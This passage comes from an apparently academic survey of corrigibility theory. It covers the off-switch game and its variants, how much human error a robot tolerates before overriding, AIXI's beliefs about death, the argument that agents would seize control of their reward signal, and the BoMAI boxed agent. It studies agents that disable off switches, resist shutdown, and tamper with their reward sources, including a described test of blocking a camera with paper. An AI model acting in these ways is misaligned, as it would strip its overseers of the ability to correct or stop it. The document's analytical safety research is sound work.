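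A further theorem covers systems with a fixed policy, such as language models, and requires no goal at all. It limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. With one shutdown state, the limit on the rate is

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is close to 1 if the system takes a long time to shut down. For $\lambda = 0.9$, the rate is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by at most 0.11, provided it is small enough for the theorem to apply. For $\lambda = 0.99$ the rate is 10,100, and the same change could remove the guarantee entirely.

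Gunter and colleagues caution that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may first resist for a while. They also note that adding a small chance of shutdown at every step makes any environment count as safe, though nobody would regard this as a solution.

### What the agent believes about power

Turner and colleagues' agent knows how its environment works. An agent with a prior over environments might expect punishment for gaining resources, and the dogmatic prior shows that such a fear can determine what an agent does. We can find the effect of this fear on the robot with a short calculation that is not in the literature. Suppose the robot's three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the robot assigns probability $c$ to receiving zero reward forever if it continues.

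1. Let $M$ be the larger of the kitchen and garden rewards. Continuing is worth $(1-c)M$ to the robot, and stopping is worth the reward for being off.
2. The reward for being off is uniform, so it is below $(1-c)M$ with probability $(1-c)M$.
3. On average $M$ is 2/3, so the robot continues with probability $(1-c)\times 2/3$.

The formula is the same as for contamination, with the robot's fear in place of the analyst's doubt. A fear above 1/4 therefore removes the majority. With 99 final states, the probability is $0.99(1-c)$.

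The two effects multiply. If the analyst's prior has a contamination of 0.15 and the robot's fear is also 0.15, neither alone brings the guaranteed probability below 1/2, but together they reduce it to $0.85 \times 0.85 \times 2/3 = 0.48$. Optimistic beliefs make continuing more likely. A robot that assigns probability 1/4 to receiving full reward forever if it continues would continue with probability 3/4.

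The analyst can reduce uncertainty about the robot's goals by studying how it was trained. Reducing the robot's own expectation of punishment is harder, because if the robot stops, it never observes whether continuing would have been punished.

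## Deferring to an off switch

For most goals, an agent that knows its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines an agent whose goal is to satisfy a human but which is unsure what the human wants. The relevant prior is the agent's own prior over the human's wishes. The paper's main result holds for every such prior, but only if the human never makes a mistake.

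### The game

A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. $U$ may be negative. The human knows its value, while the robot has only a prior over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, for a value of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

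A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least 0. Deferring costs nothing, and the robot wants to maximize the human's utility.

1. If $U$ is positive, the human allows the action. Deferring is worth the same as acting and more than switching off.
2. If $U$ is negative, the human switches the robot off. Deferring is worth the same as switching off and more than acting.
3. If $U$ is zero, all three options are worth 0.
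4. Deferring is therefore at least as good as the alternatives for every possible $U$, so it is at least as good on average, whatever weights the prior gives to those values.

Let $U^+$ be the size of the gain (zero if the action does harm) and $U^-$ the size of the loss (zero if it does good). Deferring beats acting by $E[U^-]$ and beats switching off by $E[U^+]$. The robot strictly prefers deferring over acting if its prior gives any weight to harm, and over switching off if its prior gives any weight to benefit. A robot certain that the action is good is indifferent between deferring and acting.

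*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob's prior over the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the prior is uniform between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Rob asks in both cases, but the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

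That can matter because asking usually reduces utility by some amount $c$. Rob then asks only when $E[U^-]$ exceeds $c$, so with the more confident prior he doesn't ask if $c$ is above 0.5. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, showed that the result requires human feedback that doesn't reduce utility. It also requires a robot that already aims at the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building one is a difficult open problem.

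### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, whatever $U$ is. The limit on $q$ follows in a few lines.

1. Deferring now earns the gain only when the human correctly allows a good action, and suffers the loss when the human wrongly allows a bad one. It is worth $(1-q)E[U^+] - qE[U^-]$.
2. Acting is worth $E[U^+] - E[U^-]$.
3. Deferring is better if $(1-q)E[U^-] > qE[U^+]$, which means

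$$q < \frac{E[U^-]}{E[U^+]+E[U^-]}$$

At exactly this error rate, a refusal from the human would leave the robot expecting the action to be worth 0. At a higher rate, the robot would still expect the action to do good after hearing "no". (For deferring to beat switching off as well, $q$ must be below the same fraction with $E[U^+]$ on top. That condition is the stricter one only if the robot expects the action to do harm.)

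| Robot's prior over $U$ | $E[U^+]$ | $E[U^-]$ | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.0000018 | 0.00018% |
| The same, with 1% of the weight moved to a loss of 10 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 9.2% |
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The two normal priors have the same mean, but with the narrower one the robot overrides any human who errs more than about twice in a million decisions. Moving 1% of that prior's weight to a large loss raises this limit on the error rate by a factor of about 50,000. The limit depends heavily on how much weight the prior gives to disasters, the part of a prior that people find hardest to specify.

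A contamination can reverse the preference for deferring only if its weight exceeds the tolerance $D/(D+G)$. With the wider normal prior and an error rate of 5%, deferring beats acting by $D = 0.025$. If the contamination can add only gains of up to 10, it can favour acting by at most $G = 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the tolerance is $0.025/0.525$, or 4.8%. If the human never errs, no value of $U$ favours acting, so $G$ is zero and no contamination can reverse the preference.

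Learning can also weaken deference. If the robot starts with the wider normal prior and receives 15 independent measurements of $U$, each with a standard deviation of 1, its posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$. If the measurements average 1, the limit falls from 7.1% to two in a million. Extra weight on a loss of 10 would not necessarily prevent this, because measurements near 1 would quickly rule out the hypothesis that the action is always harmful. They would not rule out harm from something the measurements don't cover.

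Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a robot might also disable its switch, find out whether the action is good, and only then decide. If this lost no utility and were perfectly reliable, it would be worth $E[U^+]$, which is $q(E[U^+]+E[U^-])$ more than deferring. If the human's error rate $q$ is above zero, the robot would therefore prefer to disable the switch under every prior that gives some probability to a gain or a loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats the absence of such alternatives as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

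### Which mistakes matter

A fixed error rate is a crude model of human judgement. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any prior and let the chance of a mistake depend on whether the action is good or bad. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. (The formula in their main theorem has the wrong reliability term for bad actions, but the proof has the right one.) From the formula in the proof, acting beats deferring when

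$$P(\text{good})\,P(\text{blocks}\mid\text{good})\times\text{average gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{blocks}\mid\text{bad})\times\text{average loss}$$

To decide whether to disable the switch, the robot compares the good the human would wrongly block with the harm the human would rightly block. Only the wrongly blocked good gives it a reason to resist. A human who approves everything never gives it that reason, but is also useless as a safeguard.

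Wängberg and colleagues model an unreliable human as one who sometimes tries to minimize utility. Later critics found this unrealistic, but with only two choices, any mistake means choosing the worse one, so the model is less strange than it sounds.

People also make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human whose errors become rarer as the size of $U$ grows. For a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the incentive to defer is

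$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how fast the probability of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human strengthen the robot's incentive to defer, and a confident belief and frequent corrections weaken it.

The error rate the robot tolerates depends on how errors vary with the stakes. Suppose the human judges $U$ with normally distributed noise. Under the wider normal prior, the robot's incentive to defer falls to zero when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.88. The human is then wrong about 16% of the time, more than twice the 7.1% the robot would tolerate if errors were equally common at all stakes. Under the narrow prior, the robot still tolerates almost no error.

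Refusing to defer is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where installing an off switch would be irresponsible. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and a robot with too little confidence is ineffective.

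Suppose the agent has the prior with 1% on a loss of 10, and the human errs 5% of the time. If the disaster really has a 1% chance, deferring is better, worth 0.94 against 0.89 for acting. If the designer invented the disaster and the narrow prior was correct, acting is worth 1.00 and deferring 0.95, so deferring out of false pessimism loses about 5% of the action's value.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent can observe some evidence $E$ for free before choosing an action $f$, then

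$$\sum_E p(E)\max_f \mathbb{E}[f\mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The agent could always ignore the evidence and take the action that looked best beforehand. Choosing the best action after each possible observation is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate. The proof doesn't depend on how the prior distributes its weight.

The result holds only if the observation doesn't change the available actions or how much the agent values their outcomes. The agent must also maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the agent's choice must not affect which state of the world is the true one, and that the prior must be proper, with a total weight of 1.

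Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions. An agent that gives special weight to its worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that an agent with a credal set can also lose from free information if it cannot ignore the signal. Even an agent that maximizes expected utility will reject free information in some situations if it gives any probability to updating wrongly. Neth argues that a sensible agent would give this some probability, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

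The objection shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common. A defender of the off-switch result could reply that an agent with a small doubt about its updating will still welcome most information. The error limit gives some idea of when a small doubt is enough to stop the robot from deferring. If the human errs 5% of the time and a noisy channel flips 3% of the answers, the robot receives a wrong answer $0.05 \times 0.97 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 7.7\%$ of the time. Under the wider normal prior, neither the human's errors nor the channel noise would stop the robot from deferring on their own, but together they do.

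Neth also distinguishes between learning what Alice thinks and deferring to her. With the prior from −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying is worth 39.68, which is less than the 40 from booking outright. Asking Alice and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Good's theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that Rob is willing to listen, and an off switch has to work even when the robot has listened and still disagrees.

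Neth accepts that Rob is right to discount an unreliable answer if Rob's prior is reasonable, but objects that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. I find this persuasive, though designers don't need the exact prior, only one that gives enough weight to serious harm. That weight must also remain sufficient as the robot learns.

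### Errors the prior leaves out

The danger is greatest if the prior leaves out the harmful possibility. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies a robot whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and ignores a later order to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average value by 2.5. Because the human can never gain more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the human does.

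Carey notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems. A robot whose prior gives harm zero probability has $E[U^-] = 0$, so its error limit is zero. If the human ever errs, the robot will attribute every shutdown order to a mistake.

A little doubt would be enough to fix this robot. Suppose it gave weight $\delta$ to the possibility of a sign error, and the human erred 1% of the time.

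1. If there is no sign error in its reward function, acting is worth 28 on average. If there is one, acting brings a gain of 2 or a loss of 50 with equal probability.
2. The expected gain is $28(1-\delta) + \delta$ and the expected loss is $25\delta$.
3. Deferring beats acting if $0.99 \times 25\delta > 0.01 \times (28 - 27\delta)$, which means $\delta > 0.011$.

A weight of just over 1.1% is enough, far below the actual 10% chance of the error. But the designers would first have to think of sign errors, and Carey argues that they would also have to think of everything else that could matter. For example, a robot might represent two different actions as one. It would then predict the human's choices perfectly while always carrying out the worse action, and it would never discover the mistake from more data.

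Carey prefers a small, verified module that shuts the robot down on command, however wrong the robot's prior is. In the example, this raises the expected value to 0.9. But the module fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the human can press the button. A complete solution would also have to remove the robot's incentive to avoid it.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

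The human in the original game knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, each player has some private information. In one example, a human wants to delete files on a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The human knows the version. The robot has written code for one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

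| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The players do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only with modern code. The human can then infer that any code the robot asks about is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even when both players are rational and want the same thing.

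Always deferring is never the best plan, whatever the prior over versions. Let $p$ be the probability of version 2.0, with both types of code still equally likely. Always deferring is worth $2p$, while running legacy code at once and deferring with modern code is worth $1.5 + 0.5p$, which is higher for every $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$, both plans are worth 2, but the robot can get 2.5 by running modern code and switching itself off when it has legacy code.

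The original result holds again if the robot's observations add nothing useful to the human's. Garber and colleagues prove that, for any shared prior over states, some optimal plan then has the robot always defer. The same is true if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed. However, a partial improvement in the human's information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the human see the full version number instead of its first digit has this effect, even though it raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33.

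Garber and colleagues assume that the two players share a prior and leave the case of different priors to future work. They also caution that the plan that maximizes the model's payoff may not be best for the human, since a simple payoff function may not capture everything people care about.

### Learning from choices

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe a robot that learns what a human wants from choices the human sends it, such as preferences between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot starts with a prior over utility functions, updates it on these choices, and then decides whether to try a new recipe or ask the human.

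They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is still uncertain about the human's utility. They also simulated 1,000 utility functions, with 30 noisy preferences for each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that represented their uncertainty, two of them only approximately, often made the same decisions. At least in small problems, this partly answers the worry that exact updating is intractable.

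Some choices have no right answer, as when a person cares about both taste and health and can't rank two dishes. In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers show that someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently each time, and so look error-prone to the robot. A robot without uncertainty will then refuse to defer, even though the person is perfectly rational. Current methods for training language models on human preferences often force people to make such choices.

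Letting people say they cannot rank two options removes this problem. The robot then has several utilities to consider. If the human is rational, no alternative is better than deferring under every one of those utilities. This guarantee is weaker than the original, because the robot may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of the prior on their results to future work. They assume that both players know the prior, which they consider unlikely in practice, and ask whether designers could choose priors that favour deference. The example with a 1% weight on a loss of 10 suggests that designers could, though the agent would then ask some unnecessary questions.

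### Putting deference ahead of the prior

Designers could instead reward deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores: for deferring, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Each score has a weight, and the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease in that order. If the task score always lies between $-B$ and $B$, a central condition is

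$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

With weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and $B = 1$, waiting gains 20 points, because the deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 12 points, irreversible effects by 5 and the task by 2. These add up to 19, so waiting scores highest for every prior over human wishes and any human error rate.

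A drawback of this robustness is that the agent would also wait for the toddler's instructions. Nayebi shows that obeying humans and benefiting them are logically independent, and proves a benefit only under further assumptions, including that the human reliably switches the agent off when its action looks worse than shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues likewise recommend giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task. They point out that enough tasks could outweigh a fixed bonus for obeying. With strict priority, the agent considers tasks only when choosing between options that obey the instruction equally well, so no number of tasks can outweigh obeying.

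Real systems would have to learn the scores and might get them wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a constant times the combined error in the scores and the planning. With the example weights and a score of −0.5 for the smallest relevant irreversible effect, the constant is 3.2, so if the combined error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2%.

The version for many decisions applies much more narrowly. It requires three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and $B\alpha_5$. One of those margins is at most $\alpha_4$. Since the first four weights are all at least $\alpha_4$, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $1 > 8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which means $\gamma < 1/9$. The theorem therefore covers only agents that put more than 88% of their total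 weight on the next reward.

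## Beliefs about death and about the source of reward

The rules of the off-switch game fix the value of shutdown at 0. AIXI has no such rule, so what it expects after its death depends on its prior. Its history stops at that point, so no later observation can correct that expectation. Similarly, as long as nobody interferes with the reward signal, AIXI can't learn from experience whether the reward comes from the task or from the signal that reports on the task.

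### Missing probability as death

Because some programs in AIXI's class stall, its beliefs form a semimeasure, with some probability left unassigned. If a program prints an observation after a certain action with probability 0.9 and otherwise stalls, the missing probability is 0.1. In general, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over every observation and reward $e$ that could come next.

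Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret $L$ as the probability that the agent dies. An agent chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if no observation comes, it never acts again. They prove that for a value-maximizing agent, missing probability has the same effect as a chance of entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Death is worth 0 as a by-product of the standard formula for value, which adds up rewards only over histories that continue.

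Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. But an agent that can die receives the constant only while it lives, so the constant can change its preferences. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but chooses it whenever it can if rewards lie between −1 and 0.

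The same reversal occurs when death is only a risk. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a steady action and a risky action both give a reward of 0.8 per step, but the risky one has a 10% chance of killing the agent before each reward.

1. The steady action is worth 0.8.
2. With the risky action, the agent collects the reward $k$ steps ahead with probability $0.9^{k+1}$. Adding these up with their discount weights gives $0.8 \times 0.474 = 0.38$, so the agent prefers the steady action.
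3. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The steady action is worth −0.2, and the risky one is worth $-0.2 \times 0.474 = -0.09$. The agent prefers the risky action.

A program can also represent death without stalling, by printing a fixed reward forever afterwards. The agent can never rule out such a program from experience, because it would have to be dead to see the evidence. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0, and an agent expects −0.2 per step from living and gives weight $q$ to programs in which death leads to −1 forever. Dying is worth $-q$, so the agent stays alive if $q$ is above 0.2. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that earns 0.8 per step would choose death only if it gave a weight above 0.8 to programs in which death leads to full reward forever. An agent that earns 0.1 would need a weight just over 0.1. Fear of death is therefore fairly robust in an agent that earns high rewards,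 but much less robust when rewards are low. These thresholds are also cases of the tolerance $D/(D+G)$ and do not come from the paper.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous. The tripwire depends on the prior as well, since in the example a weight of just over 0.2 on a bad afterlife is enough to disable it.

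### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying. For any risky environment, its class of environments also contains a safe twin that behaves in the same way but never kills the agent. The twin rescales the probabilities of the next observation so that they add up to 1. Each time the agent survives a risk, the twin gains weight relative to the risky environment. Nothing the agent could observe would reverse this, because only its death would favour the risky environment.

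If the true chance of death is 10% per step, each survived step multiplies the odds of the risky environment over a safe one by 0.9. An agent that starts with even odds and survives 50 steps gives the risky environment a weight of 0.5%. It then estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 0.05%, instead of the true 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death for the actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

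They call this counterintuitive, but the agent's belief follows correctly from its prior. Only 0.5% of agents in the risky environment survive 50 steps. If half of all agents started there and half in the safe twin, 99.5% of the survivors would be in the safe twin, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The belief is wrong only to someone who knows that the environment is risky.

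The result holds for every universal prior, because each gives the safe twin some weight. The weights only affect how long the agent takes to become confident. If the prior favours the risky environment by a million to one, surviving 131 steps brings the odds back to even.

The theorem does not cover actions the agent avoids. In Martin and colleagues' example, one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps observes nothing that distinguishes a deadly cliff from a harmless one, so the two hypotheses keep their prior odds. The agent comes to believe that it will not die, but still believes that jumping would kill it. If the agent has always avoided being switched off, the second belief is the one that matters for shutdown.

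### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that stalled programs correspond to deaths. A stalled program may just be a hypothesis that has stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about how the history continues, so that it could belong to any continuation. A semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that can be formed by assigning the missing probability to continuations.

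To get a single value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

This is the expected utility when $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure, calculated by adding up the probability that utility is at least $b$ over every threshold $b$. With a semimeasure, $\nu(u \ge b)$ includes only the probability that definitely belongs to outcomes with utility at least $b$.

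Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to a utility of 1 and 0.3 to a utility of 0.5, leaving 0.1 missing, and no outcome can have a utility below 0.2. Every outcome reaches the utility thresholds up to 0.2, so these contribute $0.2 \times 1$ to the Choquet integral. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 contribute $0.3 \times 0.9$, and those from 0.5 to 1 contribute $0.5 \times 0.6$, for a total of 0.77. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the worst possible outcome gives the same expected utility, $0.6 + 0.15 + 0.02$. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the credal set.

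The table compares the steady and risky actions under four treatments of missing probability. The figures come from a direct calculation in which the worst and best possible rewards are assumed to be the two ends of each scale.

| Treatment of missing probability | Risky action, rewards 0 to 1 (steady: 0.80) | Risky action, rewards −1 to 0 (steady: −0.20) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.38 | −0.09 | Steady on the first scale, risky on the second |
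| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.38 | −0.62 | Steady on both |
| Ignorance, assuming the best | 0.91 | −0.09 | Risky on both |
| Rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | Indifferent on both |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them. Ordinary AIXI therefore acts the same way whether its missing probability is interpreted as death or as ignorance. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the agent seek death only under the death interpretation. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent assumes the worst, and the worst case also falls by 1, so the agent avoids the missing probability on both scales.

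The two readings can disagree even when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, one action safely gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 but ends the sequence half the time. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. If the end means death, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the agent expects at least 1 per step after the end. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the first.

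None of these changes alters the prior weight of any environment. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. An agent that rescaled them would neither avoid nor seek a stall. The claim that AIXI avoids death therefore holds for a wide range of prior weights, but it depends on how one treats the probability that the prior leaves unassigned.

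### Two explanations for every reward

Missing probability matters when rewards stop, but while they continue, AIXI's behaviour depends on its beliefs about their source. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward.

Their main example is a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

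- The world hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The signal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a simple test that the agent can use to separate the two hypotheses. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the world hypothesis. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because the agent's rewards arrive through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number that the camera records, and improving the world is only one way to do that.

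Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply the same reasoning to AIXI. AIXI's hypothesis class includes the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, they expect it to end up with most of the weight. If AIXI could then find a way to take over the world and keep people away from the key, it would do so. Goal preservation would not prevent this, because AIXI's goal is already the reward it receives.

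The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out again in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. Its prior has no large bias against the signal hypothesis in favour of the world hypothesis. This is the assumption that restricts the prior.
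4. Testing which hypothesis is true costs little, according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

### How strong a bias would be needed

The third and fourth assumptions interact because an agent will give up reward to run a test only if it thinks the signal hypothesis is likely enough. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the trade-off. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step from its task and cares equally about a fixed number of future steps. The test takes up a share $c$ of those steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can then take control of the signal and earn 1 per step. Let $p$ be the weight of the signal hypothesis.

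1. Without the test, the agent earns an average of 0.8.
2. With the test, it earns $(1-c)\,[\,p + 0.8(1-p)\,]$.
3. The test is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{4c}{1-c}$$

| Share of the agent's future that the test uses up | Weight on the signal hypothesis at which testing pays | Bias toward the world hypothesis that prevents the test |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.000004 | 250,000 to 1, or 18 bits |
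| One thousandth | 0.004 | 249 to 1, or 8 bits |
| One tenth | 0.44 | 5 to 4, or 0.3 bits |
| One fifth or more | Never | None needed |

A bias of 250,000 to 1 corresponds to a difference of only 18 bits in program length, or little more than two characters of text, so changing the universal machine could easily create or remove it. Contamination mainly counteracts such a bias. Even if a base prior gives the signal hypothesis no weight, a contamination of one in 200,000 is enough to make an agent run the cheapest test in the table.

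The last row shows why Cohen regards short-sightedness as a possible remedy. An agent that cares about only five steps won't use one of them on a test. The calculation also assumes that taking control always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, the gain from taking control falls from 0.2 to $s - 0.8$, and an agent with less than an 80% chance of success has no reason to test. The fifth and sixth assumptions are there to make success likely.

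Even a strong bias only stops the agent from looking for the evidence, which may still arrive by accident, for example if a smudge on the lens makes a 3 look like an 8. Suppose the world hypothesis allows a 1% chance per step that the reward doesn't match the box, while the signal hypothesis predicts each mismatch with certainty. Each mismatch then multiplies the odds of the signal hypothesis by at least 100, so three of them overcome a bias of 250,000 to 1. A finite bias protects an agent permanently only if such accidents hardly ever happen.

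### Objections to the reward argument

Some agents would clearly have a large bias. Cohen concedes that for an agent that has only played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about the earth, a computer on it and a memory cell in that computer, but argues that economically useful agents will mostly need to model the real world anyway. Once a world-model includes the computer, specifying its memory cell takes little extra description.

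Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed the signal hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, and so be less capable. This argument is weaker, because designers could bias an agent against only one kind of hypothesis. Cohen estimates a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. These estimates are meant to be optimistic.

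Other critics deny that such agents would try to maximize reward. Turner's view that reward shapes a network during training without becoming its goal also applies here. Humans know of drugs that would stimulate the brain's reward system, but most don't organize their lives around taking them. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must form hypotheses about what produces reward and act on them. Cohen argues that humans are a poor comparison because evolution gave them many desires that they did not learn from reward.

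The video-game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but an agent could do this in games and still have other goals elsewhere. Cohen predicts that training will extend this strategy beyond games because it works, but this is not a theorem. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

Even a prior that favoured world hypotheses might not be enough for safety, because the agent could settle on the wrong one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been harmless. But they argue that when sufficiently capable systems pursue any fixed objective about outcomes, the result tends to be catastrophe, because human preferences are too complex to write down. Their argument applies even if the agent doesn't care about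 its reward signal.

### A boxed agent with a chosen prior

Designers could also choose a prior that assigns lower probability to the dangerous hypotheses. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, replies and enters rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. By the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, the episode's rewards are already fixed.

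At the start of each episode, BoMAI either hands control to a human mentor or plans with the single world-model it considers most probable. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor if its prior includes the true world-model and has finite entropy.

Even inside the box, the agent could model its reward as the number the operator enters or as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models fit the data perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, so their prior odds determine which one the agent uses. If it uses the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the stored number.

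Cohen and colleagues therefore make the prior penalize memory. Each world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only $\ell$ cells while an episode is running, and its weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model in which the current episode's rewards depend on outside events has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. A benign model, in which those rewards don't depend on outside events, can wait until the episode ends to simulate them.

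The safety proof has three steps:

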